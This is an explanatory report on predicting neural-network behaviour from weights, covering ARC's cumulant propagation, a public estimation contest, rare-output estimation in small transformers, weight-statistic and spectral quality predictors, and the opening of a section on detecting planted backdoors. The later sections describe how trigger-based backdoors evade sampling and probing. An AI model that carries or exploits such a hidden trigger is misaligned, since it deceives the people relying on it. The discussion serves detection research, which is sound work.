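The algorithm uses the coefficients to calculate the cumulants after the ReLU from those before it. In the two-layer example, the first correction to the normal estimate of 1.232 is κ(y,y,y)·a₃/6. The third cumulant κ(y,y,y) is about 1.85 and a₃ is about −0.177, so the correction is −0.055 and the estimate becomes 1.177. This removes about half of the error, although two terms are far too few for the method to work well.

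**Truncation.** The exact formula for the new cumulants has infinitely many terms, and the algorithm drops those that should be small in a wide network. For two different units i and j whose inputs are jointly normal, the new covariance is

Σₖ≥₁ (1/k!) aₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ aₖ⁽ʲ⁾ Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)ᵏ.

In a random network of width n, the covariance between different units is typically around 1/√n. At width 256 this is about 1/16 and its square is about 1/256, so the terms shrink quickly. But the covariance of a unit with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink with width. For a ReLU with input variance 2, keeping only the first term gives a variance of 0.50 instead of the correct 0.68, at any width.

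Wu and colleagues therefore treat repeated units separately, by expanding powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. With K = 2, this gives each unit's exact variance under the normal approximation. When K is odd, they also track a single number that summarises part of the next order. In their tests, the algorithm's error stopped falling with width when these two adjustments were removed, so it could no longer compete with sampling.

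**Factorisation.** The table of Kth-order cumulants has nᴷ entries, and a linear step on it takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. At width 256, the third-order table has 16.8 million entries, although many are duplicates. For K of at least 3, Wu and colleagues found a way to store the highest-order table as about nᴷ⁻¹ numbers, much as a rank-one matrix can be stored as two lists. The algorithm can keep the table in this form through every layer, which gives the same answer with about n times fewer operations when the network is wide enough.

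### The theorems

Wu and colleagues consider MLPs whose input, output and hidden layers all have width n. They draw each weight independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, a standard starting point for training, and the inputs from a standard normal distribution. The algorithm receives the weights of one network and estimates its average output over random inputs. Much of the theory of random networks instead fixes the input and averages over the weights. That average would be zero here, because the final weights are equally likely to be positive or negative.

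For a tolerance ε, sampling takes about 1/ε² forward passes of about n² operations each. Its mean squared error is of order ε², and its running time is of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that the basic version of cumulant propagation matches both. The factorised version reaches the same error in time of order

n/ε²,

which is faster by a factor of n, apart from constants.

They proved this for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, as the width tends to infinity. The proof requires ε to shrink no faster than some power of 1/n, and the faster result also requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n². The error is an average over random networks. The theorems don't cover ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, although Wu and colleagues expect that further work could extend them.

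The algorithm reaches a given error tolerance by adjusting K. Its mean squared error is of order 1/nᴷ for a network of width n, so at width 256, raising K by one should reduce the error by a factor of roughly 256 if the constants stay similar. But in narrow networks, raising K can make the estimate worse.

### Results on ReLU networks

A theorem about infinite width doesn't guarantee anything at a realistic width, so Wu and colleagues ran experiments on random ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256. Their estimates used no samples, but to check them, they measured the true averages with about 17 billion samples per network.

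With width 256 and two hidden layers, the factorised versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, they were usually 10 to 100 times better, and sometimes more than 100 times. The best versions beat sampling at operation counts spanning seven orders of magnitude. Spreading the samples evenly over the input space improved on plain sampling by a factor of only one to ten. Results for the activation functions GELU and tanh were similar to those for ReLU.

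These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When the researchers measured running time instead, cumulant propagation still did better than sampling in networks with two hidden layers, but often did worse in deeper ones. Most of the running time went on a small share of the operations, which the researchers had not optimised. They expect better code to fix this, and ARC has since launched a public contest to improve the algorithms.

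### Estimating rare events

The advantage was larger for rare events, which are ARC's main interest. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU layer of a four-layer network with a threshold function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The function's average output is therefore the probability that its input exceeds 3. They compared cumulant propagation at K = 3 with 5,695 random samples, which took about the same amount of computation.

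For probabilities well below 1/N (here about 1 in 5,700), estimating from N samples is less accurate than always guessing zero, because a single chance hit makes the estimate far too high. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, or roughly two in a million. It remained the best method down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

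An evaluator could also use the samples to estimate the mean and variance of the threshold's input, assume the input is normally distributed, and calculate how often it exceeds 3. This worked better than counting cases but worse than cumulant propagation, mainly because it ignored the third and higher cumulants. Estimating the third cumulant from the samples helped, but cumulant propagation calculated it more accurately from the weights.

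These results show that an estimator can predict a rare output without an example of one. But they concern a very simple kind of event, in which one number exceeds a threshold. For a chatbot, a catastrophic output would be a long text that a detector classifies as dangerous, and the estimator would also have to analyse the detector, itself a complicated network.

### Training on the estimates

Gradient descent can train a network on these estimates because they change smoothly with the weights. A dangerous event may be so rare that it never appears in ordinary training, in which case the model isn't trained to avoid it. Training on an estimate that includes the event's probability could teach the model to avoid it.

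Wu and colleagues tried a simple version, which they call mechanistic distillation. They started with a random "teacher" network of width 16 and trained a "student" of width 8 to imitate it, both with four hidden layers. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs A and B, which depends only on means, variances and covariances:

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

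To calculate it, they treated the teacher and student as one larger network that receives the same input twice, and ran cumulant propagation with K = 2. The student partly learned to imitate the teacher, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on samples.

This may be partly because errors from sampling tend to cancel over many steps, since the estimate is too high on some and too low on others. The mechanistic estimate has no random error, but it may be wrong in the same direction each time, and training can move the student towards weights for which the estimate is too favourable. The accuracy guarantee also applies only to random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as soon as training begins.

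### Random weights, fixed depth and known inputs

The most serious restriction is to random weights, because nobody deploys an untrained network. Dropping the higher cumulants is safe when the weights have no particular pattern, but training selects weights for their combined effect, which can make specific high-order cumulants large. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction in which the step to trained networks is still missing.

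The theorems also assume a fixed number of layers as the width grows. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, and their measurements roughly fit this. Sampling doesn't become less accurate with depth, and at width 256 with eight hidden layers, it was already more accurate than cumulant propagation with K = 4 for the same amount of computation.

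Finally, the method needs a mathematical description of the inputs, such as a normal distribution. Similar methods might work for board games or simulated physics, where the rules define the possible inputs, but nobody has a formula for the messages that people send to a chatbot.

ARC's overview proposes learning the input distribution from real examples while still analysing the model mechanistically. The reasoning is that training may have shaped the model's weights to look good to evaluators, but nothing has shaped users' messages that way, so ordinary statistics should be safe to use on them. In a very simple case, this approach is also more accurate. Suppose x is normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean that happens to be 0, and we want to estimate the average of ReLU(x) from T examples. Averaging the T values of ReLU(x) gives a squared error of about 0.34/T. Estimating the mean of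 x from the examples, then calculating the average of ReLU(x) from that estimate, gives about 0.25/T.

The gain comes from knowing in advance that x is normally distributed. For text, an evaluator would need a model of the distribution of messages that is simple enough to propagate through a network's layers and accurate enough to include the rare messages that cause failures. ARC has spent very little time on this problem, although the overview describes it as a series of bounded technical questions.

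## Does estimation from weights beat sampling on deep or trained networks?

ARC's algorithms beat sampling on wide random networks with a few layers, but their advantage shrank as the number of layers grew. In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions, ran the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest on this problem with $150,000 in prizes. Versions of sampling did best on deep, narrow networks, while methods that avoid sampling did best on wider, shallower ones. All of these networks had random weights, and researchers have achieved much less on trained ones.

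### The contest

Participants submitted programs that take the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate the average activation of every neuron over standard normal inputs. AIcrowd scored the last-layer estimates by their mean squared error against averages from a very large number of samples. Participants could use any method, including sampling, but the organisers expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it.

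Each program had a fixed budget of arithmetic operations per network.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Weights | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| Budget (operations) | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Budget in forward passes | About 65,000 | About 65,000 |

The last row is based on a forward pass taking about two operations per weight. The score was the error multiplied by the share of the budget used, or by a set minimum share if the program used less. A program could therefore also improve its score by computing less, down to that minimum. If a program went over budget, AIcrowd replaced its answer with zeros. In Phase 2, all computation had to go through AIcrowd's counting software.

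The winners were due to be announced on 15 November 2026, after a final run on networks that no participant had seen. The scores below come from the public leaderboards, so the final ranking may differ. Participants made most of the other measurements themselves.

### Why sampling did better with 32 layers

In AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the organisers report that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling. The participant jamesrahenry collected the published explanations in *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026).

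Cumulant propagation, ARC's method, makes a small error at every ReLU step, and the errors in the means contribute the most to the final error. One participant, amalgonim, measured this by replacing some of the second-order method's estimates with true values. With the true means and estimated variances, the final error was about 50 times smaller than with the true variances and estimated means.

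Another participant, hyojun_kwon, found that later layers neither damp nor amplify an error in the means. This makes sense, because the random weights are scaled so that signals stay roughly the same size from layer to layer, and an error travels through the network the same way a signal does. After 32 layers, the estimate contains errors from all of them. More computation doesn't help unless the method also tracks higher-order cumulants, whereas sampling's error keeps falling as samples are added. amalgonim found that, with the contest's budget, plain sampling had an error about 40 times lower than the second-order method.

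Higher-order methods helped less as networks got deeper. In hyojun_kwon's tests, the advantage of ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method was also unstable. The fourth-order method ran out of memory at 16 layers. A third participant, pscamillo, multiplied the second-order estimates by 0.9921, a number nobody had derived from theory, and got about the same accuracy as the third-order method with one five-hundredth of the computation.

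Sampling gets somewhat easier with depth. In a deep random ReLU network, the activations for different inputs of equal length become more similar with each layer, so the outputs vary less and the same number of samples gives a more accurate average.

Participants also improved on plain sampling. These networks have no biases, so doubling the input doubles the output. A program can therefore use a formula to average over input length and use its forward passes only for different directions. Two teams independently chose the same 66,048 directions, spread very evenly, and scored 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. A third team, SOX, used a rough analytic pass to find neurons that are almost always on or off, concentrated its samples on the uncertain ones, and also scored 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. All three methods run the network on inputs, but SOX's also needs the weights.

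These explanations may not cover the best entries. In mid-August, the leaders' errors were roughly a hundred times smaller than those of the best published method, but the leaders had not described their methods. According to jamesrahenry, errors this small were approaching the noise in the reference averages, which makes it hard to tell whether an entry is closer to the true average or only to the average of the grader's particular samples.

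### Using an analytic estimate to improve sampling

Some of the better Phase 1 entries were hybrids that used a control variate, a standard way to make sampling more accurate. Suppose we want the average of X, and we know the exact average of another quantity Y that tends to rise and fall with X. For each sample, we can then correct X for the amount by which Y happened to be too high or too low:

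X − β(Y − E[Y]).

The best choice of β reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between X and Y.

For the example network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), x₁ is an obvious control variate because its average is 0 and the output tends to rise with it. The best β is 1. The inputs (0.5, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) give outputs of 1.5, 2 and 0. Subtracting x₁ turns all three into 1, much closer to the true mean of 1.128. Over all inputs, the variance falls from 1.36 to 0.36, so about a quarter as many samples give the same accuracy.

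In a deep network, Y can be an activation in an earlier layer, and cumulant propagation can compute its average. The averages in the first layer are exact, but first-layer activations predict the output after 32 layers so poorly that using them made the score slightly worse. A control variate in the second-last layer would have reduced the variance by a factor of 110 if its average were known exactly, but the propagated averages there are poor, and any error in them goes into the final estimate. The best compromise hyojun_kwon found was layer 6, which reduced the variance by a factor of 2.4 on networks not used to tune the method.

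Team Puffi entered both a hybrid and a sampling-free method, which allows a fairly direct comparison. In *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, they report a score of 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ for the hybrid, which combines evenly spread inputs with a fitted control variate. The sampling-free method, which *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes as a variation on cumulant propagation, scored about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, or 18 times worse.

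### Why propagation did better on wider networks

The organisers chose wider, shallower networks for Phase 2 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The ratio of layers to width, L/n, fell from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64 in Phase 2. If Wu and colleagues' conjectured limit of (L/n)ᴷ is right, this change would reduce the limit on the third-order method's squared error by a factor of 8³ = 512.

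In September, 504aldo's *Everything we tried* described a third-order method that ranked about tenth and scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, compared with about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for pure sampling. Part of this roughly 200-fold advantage comes from using only a quarter of the budget, but the method's error was still more than 50 times lower than that of sampling with the full budget.

ARC's published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget. At width 1,024 the table of third-order cumulants has about a billion entries, so the algorithm stores it as a sum of contributions, one from each earlier layer. 504aldo noticed that older contributions become simpler as they pass through the network, and compressed them into a smaller shared form. Dropping them altogether made the estimates much worse. 504aldo also found that some fourth-order information was nearly proportional to the covariances, with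 one constant per layer. Using this pattern halved the error at almost no cost. (Claude wrote all of the code, while 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments.)

Hybrids helped little here. 504aldo estimated that sampling would need a control variate that cut its variance at least 33-fold to beat the analytic estimate, and the best practical one cut it 1.5-fold.

The October write-ups listed on AIcrowd's forum include two later cumulant methods with even lower scores, 1.50 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.92 × 10⁻⁹. The first score is about 1/800 of 504aldo's figure for pure sampling. Another participant reported running an exact fourth-order method at this size.

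Estimation from weights can beat sampling by a large margin at 16 layers if the network is wide enough. The contest's two phases changed width and depth together, so they don't show how well the new methods would work at 32 layers. Large language models are much wider than the contest networks, but they have dozens of layers and attention, and training has changed their weights.

Many entries also relied on constants fitted to sample networks. This works in the contest because every network comes from the same random distribution, so a constant that suits eight of them will suit the next. Such constants would be much less useful for a trained model, which may have structure that no other network shares. ARC seems aware of this problem. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC offers separate prizes for the methods that most improve understanding and is less interested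 in methods that depend heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

### Rare outputs of trained transformers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2025) reports the most relevant experiments on trained language models. Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice for the next word, using transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs came from eight simple distributions that draw each token independently. The true probabilities, measured with about four billion runs, ranged from about one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would usually produce no cases.

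Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. Importance sampling draws inputs that are likely to produce the rare output, then gives each one less weight to compensate. Suppose a model produces the output half the time when a certain token is present, and never otherwise. The token appears in one input in a million. If we draw inputs so that half of them contain the token, a quarter of the runs will produce the output. Inputs with the token are 500,000 times more common in our sample than in reality, so we divide by 500,000 and get the correct probability of one in two million. They used the model's gradients to find tokens that made the target output more likely.

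The other approach, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its final activations or scores, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. One version splits each final activation vector into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part from 65,536 runs gives about four billion artificial examples.

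Importance sampling was the most accurate method, and both it and activation extrapolation beat plain sampling. The setting probably favoured importance sampling, because in a small model with independent tokens, a search can improve an input one token at a time. It would fail for a backdoor triggered by a long secret password, since a partly correct password may have no effect, and the gradients then wouldn't guide the search. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find the trigger, but it assumes that the rare case follows the same pattern as the common ones, and a backdoor might not.

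Both approaches run the network. Importance sampling needs the weights to calculate the gradients that guide its choice of inputs, but its estimate still comes from forward passes.

### ARC's case for trained networks

For a network with one hidden layer and normal inputs, the exact formula used for the example network still works after training. Estimation gets harder when another nonlinear step follows. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC reported progress towards matching sampling on trained two-layer MLPs, which are still very far from language models. ARC expects that moving from random to trained networks in general will be much harder than what it has done so far.

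Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, returned to the organisation in 2026. *Returning to ARC* sets out the reasons for continuing its work. Christiano says the plan rests on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. For example, if simulated billiard balls keep ending up on one side of the table, someone who analyses their motion closely enough can eventually work out why. Christiano thinks this very likely applies to neural networks too, although at present the only way to learn how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem is to run it and count.

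The second bet is that explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found thousands of patterns by hand and have usually explained them by hand too. Gradient descent finds much more complicated behaviours in networks, so ARC hopes that a similar automated search could find the explanations. Christiano gives this bet less than even odds.

The contest gives a small reason to doubt the second bet. Within a few months, participants found that a factor of 0.9921 corrects the means and that some fourth-order information is proportional to the covariances. They couldn't explain either pattern when they published it, even though random networks are far simpler than trained ones. But they had little time, and few people were looking for explanations, since the prizes mostly rewarded accuracy.

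ARC also had a theoretical setback in December 2026. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes ARC's conjecture that analysis can always do slightly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling falls in proportion to 1/N, so its sum over N = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep this sum finite, which requires its squared error to fall slightly faster than 1/N.

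ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and this conjecture might have provided a substitute. Researchers or AI systems could then have searched for any estimator with a finite sum and expected it to be mechanistic. ARC did find such estimators for several problems, including random logic puzzles. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture, and ARC checked the counterexample in the proof assistant Lean, so the main conjecture is very likely false. Some versions of sampling with evenly spread inputs also have a finite sum, so the test would not have singled out mechanistic methods anyway.

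The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues say it makes them only slightly less confident in the whole programme. That seems reasonable, since the principle never required analysis to beat sampling on every problem. They are more critical of their decision to spend about a person-year on a formal problem when they could have predicted that AI would soon have a good chance of solving it. ARC is now putting more effort into conceptual work and infrastructure, to be ready for AI systems that can do more of the technical work.

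Christiano estimates a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals are to automatically and efficiently find explanations of models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

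## What do statistics of the weights predict about a network's quality?

ARC tries to deduce a network's behaviour from its weights. Looking for correlations instead takes much less work. Researchers collect many trained networks whose accuracy they already know, compute statistics of each one's weights, and fit a formula that predicts accuracy from those statistics. They can then predict a new network's accuracy from its file alone. This works very well for networks that resemble the ones in the collection, and much less well for others.

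### A collection of 120,000 networks

Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained about 120,000 small convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same small filters at every position. The networks all had the same architecture, with 4,970 weights including biases. Each was trained to recognise either handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) or objects in small photographs (CIFAR-10). The researchers chose the training settings at random, so some networks learned nothing and others did fairly well. The best reached 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

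Each network was summarized by 56 numbers: the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of the weights, and the same seven statistics of the biases, for each of its four layers. A standard method based on decision trees was trained to predict accuracy from these numbers on half of the networks and tested on the other half. On CIFAR-10 its predictions had an R² of 0.984, meaning that the squared error was 1.6% of what it would be if the method always predicted the average accuracy. On the other tasks R² was between 0.986 and 0.993. Using all 4,970 weights instead of the statistics gave a slightly lower R² on CIFAR-10 (0.970), probably because such a long list is harder to learn from.

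Unterthiner and colleagues also measured how well the predictions ranked the networks, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. Within a task, τ was between 0.85 and 0.93, so at least 92% of pairs were in the right order. When they applied a predictor to networks trained on a different task, τ fell to between 0.60 and 0.80. These predictors' accuracy estimates were often far off, because most MNIST networks exceeded 60% accuracy and no CIFAR-10 network did.

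### What the predictor picks up

A high R² is easier to get here because many of the networks had barely learned anything, and separating those from the rest already explains much of the variation. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with two common optimisers, the largest bias in the final layer was below 0.1 for every network in the near-chance group and above 0.1 for all the others. Biases started at zero, so this difference may show little more than which networks had started to learn.

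Training settings also predict accuracy fairly well. On CIFAR-10, seven of them predicted it with an R² of 0.934 without any weights, although the weight statistics cut the remaining error by about three quarters.

Training and test accuracy hardly differed in this collection, so a predictor fitted to it could not be trained to detect overfitting. Unterthiner and colleagues tried one on 216 larger networks (ResNets) that could overfit. τ was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for the three network widths. The predictions matched training accuracy somewhat better than test accuracy.

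Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026), in *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, used weight statistics to help forecast the final accuracy of partly trained networks, so they could stop the weakest ones early. In three populations of larger image classifiers, keeping the networks with the highest current accuracy produced a final network that was, on average, 6.4 percentage points worse than the best. Forecasting from each network's accuracy and loss so far reduced this gap to 0.5 points, and adding weight statistics reduced it to 0.2. In six populations of convolutional networks, adding weight statistics made the choice of networks slightly worse.

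Städeli and colleagues warn that when networks differ mainly in width or training settings, the weight statistics may partly reflect those differences. In one population of networks with varying widths, the statistics identified the best networks almost perfectly. One would have to compare this result with a forecast based on width alone to find out how much the trained weights contributed.

### Power laws in the eigenvalues

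Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney have looked for a statistic that needs no collection of example networks. Their theory, heavy-tailed self-regularisation, concerns the eigenvalues of each weight matrix, and their tool for computing them is called WeightWatcher. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, describe the method. For a weight matrix W with N rows and M columns, it forms

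X = WᵀW / N

and computes the M eigenvalues λ of X. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the layer amplifies inputs along one direction. In a large untrained network, the weights are random and the eigenvalues stay within a predictable range. Training makes some of them much larger, and the upper part of their histogram often roughly follows a power law:

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α).

If α is 2, eigenvalues twice as large are four times rarer, and if α is 4, sixteen times rarer. A low α means a heavy tail with many large eigenvalues, which, in the theory, is a sign that the layer has learned correlations at many scales. Values between 2 and 4 count as healthy, while higher values suggest too little training and lower ones suggest overfitting.

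To compare whole networks with L layers, Martin and colleagues combine the exponent with the size of the largest eigenvalue:

α̂ = (1/L) Σ αₗ log λmax,ₗ.

Martin and colleagues computed this for public image classifiers and compared it with the published accuracies. Lower values went with higher accuracy. The ranking was perfect for five ResNets and four DenseNets, and τ had a magnitude of 0.93 for six VGG networks and 0.89 for a further 19 ResNets. The largest eigenvalue alone ranked the first three groups equally well. The five ResNets also become more accurate with depth, so counting their layers would have given the same perfect ranking. The plain average of α was worse at ranking good models, but Martin and colleagues found it better at distinguishing well-trained from poorly trained ones.

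The combined measure can also change when the network's function doesn't. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying the first matrix by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves every output the same. This rescaling multiplies the first layer's eigenvalues by 100 and divides the second's by 100. If the layers' exponents are 2 and 4 respectively, and the logarithm is to base 10, α̂ falls by 2, which makes the network look better. Comparisons therefore make sense only among networks whose developers scaled and trained them in similar ways.

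### When the trend reverses

In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026), Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, including Mahoney, repeated the comparison on old and new weights from the same public library. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if a lower α̂ always goes with higher accuracy. The correlation was −1.00 for the original ResNets, but only −0.20 for the ResNets available in May 2026, after the library had replaced many of its weights with better-trained ones. In ConvNeXt, a newer family, it was +1.00, so the ranking was exactly backwards. In Swin, a family of vision transformers, it was +0.89.

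Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers have tuned the newer weights so thoroughly that the old measures no longer apply. If so, α̂ tracked a by-product of how people trained networks at the time. This is a serious problem for evaluation because the models people most want to evaluate are usually new.

An outside test also gave mixed results. In *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, Preen and Smith (2026) trained 44 MLPs on each of two datasets, varying their depth, width and training settings. A metric closely related to α̂ correlated with test accuracy at −0.22 on CIFAR-10, which was not statistically significant, and at +0.44 on a dataset of numerical tables. Stable rank, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, rose with accuracy on both datasets, whereas the theory associates a low stable rank with good generalisation. Preen and Smith think stable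 rank mostly reflected network size.

The study was mainly about privacy, and its results there were better. Stable rank correlated at 0.87 and 0.60 with the success of an attack that determines whether a particular record was in the training data. These correlations were stronger than those for the gap between training and test accuracy, a common warning sign.

### Reordering the hidden units

Both kinds of statistics discard information about where each weight sits, and some of that information matters. In the example network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the first matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Swapping the rows only changes the order of the two hidden units, so y stays the same. Swapping the two entries of the second row instead gives

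y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

which is a different function. For the input (−1, 0), it gives 1 where the original gives 0. Each change just moves the −1 to another place in the matrix. The mean, variance and quartiles can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can the eigenvalues, which equal 1 throughout. In the same way, someone could shuffle the weights within each layer of a good classifier and probably reduce it to guessing, while the prediction from the 56 statistics would stay exactly the same.

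A predictor that reads every weight in its place avoids this problem, but it can mistake identical functions for different ones. Reordering the hidden units of any layer, along with the matching weights in the next layer, changes the file but not the function it computes. This is called permutation symmetry. Each of Unterthiner and colleagues' networks has three layers of 16 filters, so the same function has (16!)³, or about 10⁴⁰, equivalent files. An ordinary predictor would have to learn from examples that they all compute the same function.

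*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) lists several architectures with this symmetry built in. DWSNets and Neural Functional Networks update each weight using its own value and sums over related weights, such as those in its row or column. Reordering the units only reorders the result, and a final averaging step removes the order. Other methods turn the network into a graph, with units as points and weights as connections, so the order of the units doesn't matter. ScaleGMN also handles the kind of rescaling that changed α̂.

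Attention has a larger symmetry. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W_Q with AW_Q and W_K with (A⁻¹)ᵀW_K leaves every attention score unchanged. Transformer-NFN accounts for this symmetry.

### Reading weights or running a few inputs

A predictor can avoid the problem more simply by using outputs instead of weights, because all 10⁴⁰ files give the same output for the same input. ProbeGen, which Kahana and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns a small set of artificial inputs, called probes, runs every network on them, and predicts accuracy from the outputs. It learns the probes together with the predictor, so that their outputs are the most informative about accuracy. Sarangi and colleagues' own method, HiddenProbe, also records the activations. Both methods run the network, usually on 128 probes, or 256 for transformers.

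The table shows Kendall's τ for predicting test accuracy, as Sarangi and colleagues report it. All five columns of results measure accuracy prediction. (They also tested the methods on networks that each encode a single image, where the task was to classify the image. Those results don't concern the quality of a network.)

| Method | Runs the network? | Small CIFAR-10 networks | Small SVHN networks | CIFAR-10 networks of varied design | Transformers for digits | Transformers for news topics |
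|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | No | 0.914 | 0.843 | 0.719 | 0.881 | 0.841 |
| Best symmetry-aware reader | No | 0.941 | 0.931 | 0.874 | 0.911 | 0.914 |
| ProbeGen | Yes | 0.957 | 0.873 | 0.932 | 0.898 | 0.885 |
| HiddenProbe | Yes | 0.965 | 0.957 | 0.940 | 0.920 | 0.916 |

Building in the symmetries clearly helps. The best weight readers beat ProbeGen in three of the five columns, including both transformer columns. Probing has its largest advantage where the networks vary in design, probably because outputs are easier than weights to compare across architectures. HiddenProbe scores highest in all five columns, but its lead over the best weight reader on the transformers is at most 0.009.

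Reading the weights instead of running the network saves little time when the networks are tiny. On a benchmark of 55,000 such networks, ProbeGen, which runs them, took 109 seconds, while three symmetry-aware readers, which don't, took between 91 and 175. An evaluator who has labelled test data could simply measure the accuracy, and Unterthiner and colleagues acknowledge that this would probably be hard to beat. Their main aim was to learn what training does to weights. Even without data, an evaluator can run the network on inputs generated from the network itself, as Dean and Sarkar (2023) did in *Fantastic DNN Classifiers and How to Identify them without Data*.

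Probing has a blind spot that reading weights could in principle avoid. Sarangi and colleagues prove that no finite set of probes can identify every ReLU network. For example, the function

ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − w) + ReLU(x − 2w)

is zero everywhere except for a small peak between 0 and 2w. With a small enough w, the peak fits between any two probes. A backdoor has a similar effect, since it changes the output only for unusual inputs. But the weight readers in the table learned to predict average accuracy, which such a peak barely affects, so they have no reason to detect it either.

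### Large language models

The transformers in the table have two blocks and a 32-dimensional residual stream. Sarangi and colleagues leave language models to future work. The main obstacle is that these methods learn from thousands of comparable networks, and nobody trains thousands of large language models from scratch.

Spectral measures don't need a collection, and some developers already use them. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), the developers of this language model with 11 billion weights monitored α during part of its training and used it to help choose between versions. They don't report testing whether α predicted quality. Measures of the weights' overall size may not carry over from image classifiers to language models. Wilson and colleagues cite *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) for the finding that better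 language models have larger weights, the opposite of the pattern in image classifiers.

Wilson and colleagues propose a new measure, which they derive from Bayesian statistics. Apart from a constant, it is

½ log (arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues),

calculated for the final layer only. A lower value should mean a better model. It had a correlation of −0.71 with accuracy across the library's current image classifiers, but only after they excluded vision transformers and networks that use a technique called dropout, for which it failed.

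They also tried a version of it on two families of language models. Its correlation with benchmark scores was −0.66 for six Pythia models (410 million to 12 billion weights) and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models (2 billion to 397 billion). With only six models, two unrelated rankings would agree at least as well as the Pythia rankings about 9% of the time, and at least as well as the Qwen3.5 rankings about 5% of the time. Larger models in a family also tend to score higher, so the number of weights might predict the scores as well or better.

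The measure followed test loss much more closely during the training of single models, with correlations of 0.986 for Pythia-1B and 0.965 for Pythia-12B. But loss mostly falls during training, so any quantity that changes steadily over the same period would correlate strongly with it. The result also depends on which weights the measure uses. For the query and key matrices of Pythia-12B, the correlation had the wrong sign in most layers.

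## Can a planted backdoor be found in the weights?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual word. Someone who tampers with a model's training data can plant one, and people who download public models usually can't check how they were trained. Predictors of average accuracy are little help in finding backdoors, but researchers can train similar predictors to distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones.

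Backdoors are the hardest case for testing because the model behaves normally without the trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ candidates. Even if the model rarely fails in ordinary use, an attacker who knows the trigger may be able to cause a failure every time. Looking for traces of the backdoor in the weights doesn't require guessing the trigger.

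### How a backdoor can leave a trace

To plant a backdoor, training has to teach the network a strong response to a small cue. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, looked for signs of this in adapters, which are small files of changes to a larger model. The most common kind, LoRA, stores the change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices:

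ΔW = BA.

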